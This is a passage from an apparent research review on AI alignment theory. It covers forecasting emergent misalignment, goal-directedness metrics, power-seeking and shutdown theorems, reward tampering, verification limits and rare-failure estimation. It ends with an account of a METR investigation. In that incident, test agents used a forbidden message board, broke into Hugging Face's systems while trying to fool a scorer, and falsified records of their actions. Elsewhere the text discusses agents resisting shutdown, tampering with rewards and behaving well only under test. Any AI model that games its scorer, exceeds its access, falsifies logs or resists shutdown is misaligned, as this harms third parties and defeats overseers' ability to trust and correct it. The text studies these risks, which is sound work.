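None of the accounts predicts the size of the effect before training. The Bayesian formula would predict it if we knew each author's starting probability and behaviour, but nobody has measured these for a real model. For the efficiency account, we would need to know how efficient every broad and narrow solution is, and for the accumulation account, the direction of every future step.

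Measurements on the original model predict which questions will be worst affected. Distance predicts how the questions rank but not how harmful the answers will be, because the same correlation could occur whether the harmfulness scores ran from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 90. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations to explain between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores between questions, but they had to fit their predictions to scores from models they had already fine-tuned. In Nadaf's experiment, the first training step predicted which questions' answers would change most, with a correlation of nearly 0.8, though much of this reflected how easily answers to each question change under any training.

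Larger models tend to be more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between the number of parameters and the strength of the effect, so size accounts for less than half of the variation among their models. None of the explanations includes a formula for this relationship.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict emergent misalignment without settling its cause. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning usually does. Their best method has a language model rate how strongly and how broadly the training data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier runs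 and how often the target model already misbehaves.

They tested the method on five stronger models and on datasets it hadn't seen. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, the method assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure about 80% of the time. Leading language models did so 48% to 65% of the time when asked directly, and guessing would give 50%. The method's average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting the overall frequency of about 22%. The method forecasts only whether a failure will emerge, not how severe it will be.

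Chen and colleagues also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice questions, but they improved little in an audit of open-ended behaviour.

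## What decision theory says about goal-directed models

Decision theory starts from an agent with a goal and works out which choices would serve that goal. Its results apply to a trained model only as far as something like a goal guides the model's behaviour. Training on rewards doesn't guarantee such a goal, and a model that gives harmful answers after narrow training may not have one.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between systems that have been optimised for something and systems that themselves optimise for something. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well, but the network it produces may not be one. An image classifier, for example, doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph. If a network does learn to search over plans, what developers know about the learning algorithm's safety may not apply to it.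 Developers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a network is searching, since an agent that plans a route may take the same steps as one that has memorised it.

Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the idea that an agent trained on rewards comes to pursue reward. The simplest policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, updates a network like this:

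change in weights = learning rate × reward × ∇ ln π(a | s)

The last term is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken more likely. The reward only sets how far the weights move in that direction. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

In the essay, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, an agent can be a reward optimiser without representing reward internally. Turner expects that ordinary training won't usually produce such agents. A note from 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. An agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction does pursue reward, because its designers built it that way.

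A network can learn through the update rule without pursuing reward, but the rule doesn't rule out that it will pursue reward. If training covers enough different tasks, a policy of working out what the scorer checks may get more reward than any other policy, and the same updates would strengthen it. Defenders of work on optimal policies add that developers often use algorithms that would converge to the best policy given unlimited training. Knowing how that policy would behave is useful even if no real model reaches it.

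### Measuring how far behaviour follows a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper measures how much it helps. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

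The method first predicts how a mouse with this goal would behave at different levels of competence. Each prediction makes an action's probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β is the level of competence, and otherwise leaves the behaviour as random as possible. The score uses whichever β predicts the mouse best:

goal-directedness = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

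If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence.

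MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where the wind can blow an agent over a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, because more policies then succeed by accident. But when they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the same behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its path better.

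The result depends on which goals the analyst considers. Any policy that never randomises looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model for pursuing the text it writes would reveal little. An analyst who overlooks an agent's real goal may get a misleadingly low score. The measure also covers only the situations in the test, so it couldn't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the end" in CoinRun's original training levels.

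*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals inside a network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score is relative to a choice of variables. A relative score can still be useful, for example to check whether further training has made an agent pursue a particular outcome more consistently in a fixed environment.

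### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of error again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

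The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, 500 software problems and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. In every setting, incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The questions that led to longer attempts were also harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar.

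Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced incoherence, because it lowered the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world usually can't average attempts, since it can't undo its actions and start again.

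Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a high score doesn't rule out a goal. The table applies one of their definitions, the Brier score, to invented answer patterns for a four-option question.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
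| 60% right, the rest spread over three wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 60% right, the rest always the same wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 95% right, the rest always the same wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

By this measure, a model that sabotages one run in twenty, always in the same way and for the same purpose, is 95% incoherent. The measure separates constant failures from occasional ones, but either kind can be purposeful or aimless. This limitation doesn't explain the trend with reasoning length, because models made more errors on the questions that took longest, and in the last two rows more errors mean lower incoherence.

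The tasks also had undisputed correct answers. Hägele and colleagues say the tasks therefore involved no meaningful error in the training objective. They expect such errors to dominate when the objective is poor and the model is capable. So the experiments can't show how much of a model's misbehaviour comes from reward hacking.

In a separate test, the researchers trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that finds the minimum of a four-dimensional bowl-shaped function step by step. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than how to get there steadily. But these networks learned to copy single steps. Rewarding them for reaching the minimum might have taught them to correct their own drift.

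### Why most goals favour the branch with more endings

Suppose that a model does pursue a goal, but nobody knows which one. Some choices may still be more likely than others. Imagine an agent at a fork with these end states:

left → A
right → B, C or D

The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and its only objective is to maximise its long-run average reward. If the four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible reward functions. A is the best state in 6 of them and one of the three states on the right is best in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three times as many reward functions as going to A.

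Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They argue that swapping the rewards of A and B turns every reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right, so at least as many must favour right. "Most" reward functions here means most ways of rearranging a given set of rewards over the states. The theorem needs no assumption about the rewards, but it counts every arrangement equally.

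Here, a state's power means the best return an agent can get from that state, averaged over a range of reward functions and leaving out the reward for the state itself. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 once it is in A, and 3/4 from the junction on the right, because the maximum of three draws averages 3/4. An agent that goes right is therefore seeking power in this sense.

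Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The same result holds for any single end state, so an optimal robot will also tend not to stay forever in one particular corner of a room. But the robot can pass through the corner on the way to somewhere else, whereas shutdown rules out every other end state, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown altogether.

The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent sees everything, and only if the options that follow one choice include a copy of those that follow the other. Turner and colleagues also give an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They don't establish when an agent that keeps its own options open would take options away from people.

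### Agents that aren't optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that choices are optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from left to right if every setting that leads it left can be rearranged into one that leads it right. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings lead right as left. At the fork, we can swap A's reward with that of B, C or D, so n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

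Many procedures meet this condition, including one that ignores rewards and picks an end state at random. A tendency to go right is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A procedure that always goes left doesn't meet the condition, and neither does one too weak to reach the other options. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards for collecting items will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget, since developers want methods that can teach many tasks. They speculate that sufficiently capable trained agents will therefore tend to seek power.

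The direction of the tendency depends on what is rewarded. Suppose that four of the five moves in the game kill the character and only climbing down is safe. If rewards depend only on the first move, four in five arrangements of rewards favour a fatal move. If they depend on where the character ends up, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a character that survives can reach far more endings. We therefore need to know something about a trained model's goals before we can apply the theorem to it.

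### How much the theorems predict

As with the counting argument for scheming, the likely outcome depends on which goals training favours, and training doesn't pick goals by shuffling rewards at random. Someone designing a robot to stop on request will try to make stopping the best outcome whenever someone asks. If training makes A ten times as likely to be an agent's favourite as each of the other states, the agent goes left in 10 cases out of 13. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents also depended heavily on which objects they had learned to reach. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

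Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and still finds only limited support for the idea that nearly any goal leads to the same dangerous behaviour. He distinguishes the claim that having power would help an agent from the claim that seeking it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet most don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring its owner milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

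Gallow finds that an agent with random goals tends to favour three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that keep its goals unchanged, and those that allow more choices later. He finds no similar tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. The tendencies he finds are weak, because a favoured act is more likely than if the agent picked at random, but its probability may still be below 50%. If there were 100 available acts, for example, a favoured act might have a probability of only 2%.

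Critics replied that most random goals would make control over the future very valuable, so agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow answered that, given any two complete plans, an agent that sticks to its plans is equally likely to prefer either one. More plans begin with a step that keeps options open, which favours that step. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger in general.

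The fork shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose the value of each possible outcome is independent of the others and equally likely to be above or below average. The left branch now has two certain end states, while each of the three plans on the right is a lottery over a huge number of outcomes. The good and bad outcomes in each lottery nearly cancel, so every plan on the right is worth about the average. The agent goes left whenever at least one of the two certain states is better than average, which happens 75% of the time, even though the right branch offers more plans.

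Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the informal argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, including whether a step counts if it raises the chance of success from zero to almost zero. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges the tendency towards goal preservation that Gallow accepts.

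Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that they will contains some truth but may not predict much, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power. For example, money and free time make different things possible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still treat the expectation that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation as one of the main difficulties for alignment.

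### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its own objective can have a reason to accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) model this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off or wait for a person who can either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know the action's value to the person, U, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right decision, then compared with the robot's best choice on its own,

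gain from waiting = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The gain is never negative, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the household robot is about to throw away a box of papers from the attic. Throwing them away is worth 1 if they are rubbish and −1 if the owner wants them.

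| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act alone | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

At 60% confidence, the robot does better by waiting even if the owner is wrong 20% of the time. At 90%, it waits only if the owner is wrong less than 10% of the time. A robot that is certain never gains by waiting, and it loses whenever the owner might be wrong. In general, if the robot would otherwise act, it should defer only to someone whose chance of error is lower than its own.

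But the robot uses its own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose flawed feedback has made it 99% confident that the papers are rubbish. It will then act unless the owner errs less than 1% of the time, even if the papers are the owner's diaries. More data, whether right or wrong, weaken the incentive by making the robot more confident. The argument also assumes an agent that compares expected values. A language model may not choose its actions this way, even if its output expresses uncertainty.

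### Why a shutdown button is hard to ignore

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why such an agent is hard to design. In outline, an agent that meets some conditions that look mild will try to influence the button whenever it prefers one state of the button to the other. Competent agents will often have such preferences, and patient ones will make sacrifices to act on them.

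These preferences are hard to avoid. Suppose that the household robot prefers cleaning three rooms to cleaning one. To leave the button alone, it should be indifferent between cleaning three rooms and stopping because the owner presses the button, and also between cleaning one room and stopping. But if both are exactly as good as stopping, they are exactly as good as each other, which contradicts the robot's original preference. So in at least one of the two cases, the robot must have a preference about whether the button is pressed.

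The more the robot values the future, the more it will give up to prevent its owner from stopping it. Suppose that the robot cleans one room a day, would otherwise run for 100 days, and faces a 10% chance that the owner stops it today. Preventing that is worth 10 rooms if the robot values all days equally, but only a tenth of a room if it cares only about today. However, a robot that cares only about today would be useless for long projects.

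The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete: for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. People's preferences often aren't complete. Someone might have no preference between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse, and still have none if the teaching job pays £10 more. If they had considered the two exactly equal, the extra £10 would have made them prefer teaching. Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which the button is pressed at the same time. Then the robot could prefer three rooms to one without comparing either with stopping. Whether training can reliably produce such preferences is an empirical question.

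### When an agent has a reason to alter its reward

A causal influence diagram helps to find such incentives before anyone builds the agent. MacDermott and colleagues describe it as a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities in which arrows show direct causal influence. An agent that optimises some result can have an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its decision to that result. If no path runs through a variable, there is no such incentive. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply this idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. For a household robot that can reach its own settings, a simple diagram has two paths:

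action → rooms → reward
action → scoring rule → reward

The designer wants the robot to use only the upper path. Suppose the robot works for two days and gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. It can clean one room each day, or it can spend the first day changing the reward to 10 per room and clean one room on the second.

| Plan | Reward under the rule in force each day | Reward under the original rule |
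|---|---|---|
| Clean, then clean | 2 | 2 |
| Change the rule, then clean | 10 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the reward it will actually receive changes the rule. Everitt and colleagues propose that agents instead judge future plans by the current rule. The robot then scores both days' work by the original rule, so it gains nothing by changing the rule for the second day and wastes the first day doing so. Judging plans this way removes the lower path from the calculation.

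Two problems remain. First, the robot usually sees the rooms through a camera, so it can still gain reward by changing the image, for example by covering the lens or sweeping dirt under the rug. Second, a robot that judges the future by its current rule may resist legitimate changes to that rule. If the owner plans to reward gardening from tomorrow and the robot expects to follow the new rule, all its future work looks worthless under the current one. Everitt and colleagues propose that the robot plan as if it will always follow its current rule, so that it expects no gain from preventing the change.

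The diagram applies to an agent that plans well and knows these paths exist. A model trained by policy gradients may never discover that it can change its scoring rule, in which case training can't reinforce that behaviour. But a developer can't rely on the model not discovering this if training rewards smaller exploits, since MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn reward hacking in training can also start to misbehave in other ways.

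## Why rigorous explanations of large trained models are hard to give

The theorems in earlier sections assume that the true objective is known. We could calculate the household robot's regret because we specified what its owner wanted. Nobody has the true objective function for a real model, so we can't test exactly whether its behaviour is unintended.

An evaluator has to check something more definite than "the model writes buggy code". Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a property that a computer can check, which is whether GPT-4 answers yes when shown the code and asked if it contains bugs. This property is exact, but it is a proxy, so code will pass if GPT-4 misses its bugs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar point about training, where reward models, preference data and written principles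 move the difficulty into the specification.

Some requirements do not have this problem. "The agent contacts no computer outside this list" is exact, and breaking it is a failure whatever else the designer wants. But a list of such rules is unlikely to cover everything a designer cares about, so a model can follow all of them and still behave in unintended ways.

### What undecidability rules out

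Even when a property is defined exactly, there may be no general method for checking whether a program has it. Rice's theorem (1953) covers properties of how a program's outputs depend on its inputs, such as "never gives instructions for making a weapon". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's description, such as "has at most 100 states", which anyone can check by counting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for AI systems that can carry out any computation.

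*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) sketches a proof that no checker can read any model's code and always report correctly whether the model is aligned. If such a checker existed, someone could write an adversarial model that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the answer is "aligned", and behaves well if the answer is "misaligned". The checker would then be wrong about that model, whichever answer it gave.

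This doesn't rule out checking one particular network. A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input has finitely many possible inputs, so a developer can in principle run it on all of them and check the outputs. The adversarial model doesn't work here because it would have to run the checker inside itself, which it can't do if the checker needs more computation than the network performs.

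*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some systems are safe even though a given formal framework can't prove it. This limit doesn't apply to a finite table either, since listing every case is a proof.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible inputs of 33 tokens, too many to run a model on each one.

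An agent that can store files and run programs indefinitely comes closer to the theorem's assumptions. Limiting its memory and running time makes the problem finite again, though still far too large to check case by case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but argues that no general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

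### The price of a proof

Someone who understands how a network works can prove facts about its behaviour without checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers. Each model received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough that the researchers could check them all and compare the result with shorter proofs.

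The researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input counts, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The models then copy whatever receives the most weight.

This explanation makes some cases redundant. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, it is enough to check inputs that end in 25, have 40 as their largest number and contain at most one of 12 and 7. Attention takes a weighted average, so if neither 12 nor 7 can cause an error on its own, a mixture of them can't either.

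Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates a model's accuracy, whatever its weights are. The second runs that calculation on the model's actual weights to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation uses the worst case. The table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column shows how many more numbers are needed to describe a model fully, given the explanation.

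| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. After that, the guarantees weaken quickly. The proofs in the last two rows use different methods to bound a sum of two quantities that depend on the same number. The cruder method takes the worst case of each quantity separately, as if that number could have two values at once. The better method reduces this error by first moving the average of one quantity into the other.

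More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assume that attention follows one simple pattern. The closer a model came to that pattern, the tighter its guarantee, even for proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, closeness to the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness between models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, since both accuracy and simplicity improve the guarantee.

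A guarantee about average accuracy can still allow many failures. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% allows errors on up to about 787,000 inputs, while the models actually fail on about 13,000. Such a proof shows that the solution works as described, but doesn't explain why training produced it.

Gross and colleagues see the accumulation of small errors as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors unaccounted for, each of which could shift the result by 1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total shift of 100, even though the total will typically be about 10 if the directions are unrelated. In the experiments, one bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors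 don't accumulate.

Gross and colleagues' models had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models use. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing such estimates. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu start from mathematicians' informal practice of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 100 small errors, an estimator would treat their directions as independent and put the total shift at about 10. If someone then showed that a common cause pushes all the errors the same way, the estimate would rise to 100.

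This kind of reasoning gives no guarantee, because an unnoticed connection can make the estimate badly wrong. It also has no settled rules. The 2022 paper found no formal framework for it and gives examples in which choosing arguments selectively keeps an estimate from reaching a reasonable value.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates 10 but predicts that further arguments will raise the estimate to 15 on average, it should estimate 15 now. The paper also discusses a "no-coincidence principle", which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If this principle fails for trained networks, some of their behaviour may have no explanation of this kind.

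Wu and Hilton, both at ARC, tested the idea on rare outputs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. They then chose next tokens that each model outputs with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once.

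Importance sampling methods look for inputs that produce the rare output, then correct their estimates for having favoured those inputs. The method based on independence instead splits each of the network's internal states into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every possible way, so a thousand samples give a million combinations. If an output requires a one-in-300 value of each part, it occurs only about once in 90,000 runs. A thousand samples will probably miss it, but the million combinations will probably include it.

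Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but methods that search for a dangerous input can fail completely when that input is hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input. No search will find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random.

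A model with a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour could present the same difficulty. A method that doesn't need examples of failures could also give developers a new way to train against rare ones, by changing the weights to lower their estimated probability. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

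Parulekar and Liu (2026) qualify these results in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up that used the same models and inputs. They point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs. The independence method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and a language model's internal states contain extreme values that make such dependence likely.

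Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the output, varies them, and repeats with a stricter standard. If one state in ten passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The method still relies on a simplified model of the internal states. By default, this model treats their coordinates as independent, and the researchers traced some severe underestimates to this simplification.

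Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with a formula in which r is the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

Under this formula, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4. The independence method beat the new one on this measure because it erred on the high side, which the formula penalises less. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model.

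Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026), who estimated the outputs of wide networks without running samples. Their method can beat sampling, including on rare events, but the networks had random weights. Training creates the connections that a presumption of independence leaves out, so success on random networks may not carry over to trained ones. All the tests on language models involved a single output token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many steps.

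### What a clean test record can show

Without a proof or a reliable estimate, developers have to rely on tests. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 trials, that bound is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure.

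The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, and the model nearly always responds to a prompt in the same way, the tester has effectively observed only 100 cases. The bound is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

It also applies only to inputs like those in the test, a restriction it shares with generalisation bounds. People who try to make a model misbehave will choose inputs that were very rare during testing. As Wu and Hilton observe, a test that finds no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, but the difference could matter a great deal once someone starts searching for the failure.

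These limits concern rare failures. Tests can reveal common ones quickly, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on coding tasks.

Developers can also monitor a model while people use it. They then don't have to guess the inputs in advance, but the monitor has to be able to detect failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Classifiers did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context.

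A model that can tell tests from ordinary use is harder to assess, because it may behave well only in tests. Even ten thousand tests without a failure would then be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive in use. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't satisfy it by accident, and the probability could be far too small for current methods to estimate.

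### Explaining the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can explain with unusually good access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on a message board they weren't supposed to have. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

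METR traces the attack to how the agents expected OpenAI to score their work. Many tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

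OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The real scoring rule can't explain the attack by itself, because an agent that knew the rule would not have needed to investigate it. A full explanation must also include the agents' mistaken assumption about the rule, which METR could identify only because it had their written reasoning.

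The evidence is strongest on what the agents did. METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the transcripts and estimates that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. However, many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

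The evidence about motives is weaker. METR had AI agents label the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, with more than one reason allowed per agent. The labels listed an interest in the scorer for 97 agents and an interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. When METR asked for a single main motive, the label was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and considers the two motives hard to separate. The figures support its cautious statement that learning about the scorer "seemed" to be the main aim, but they don't measure how strong each motive was.

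GPT-5.6 Sol produced the labels, and it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had presented some of the evidence misleadingly. But the investigators couldn't have covered so much material in six days without AI assistance.

Even perfect labels would describe only what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its actions, or give a reason that made no difference. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This is some evidence against deliberate pretence in their reasoning, though candid reasoning can still be incomplete.

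A better test would be to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes, as Shah and colleagues did with longer training episodes in their grid game. Researchers could tell new agents that nobody will inspect their transcripts, or give them only tasks that they can complete. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The transcripts don't provide a natural comparison either, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR's dataset covered only those that used the message board.

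The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies address its causes. METR estimates that such investigations could take weeks or months.

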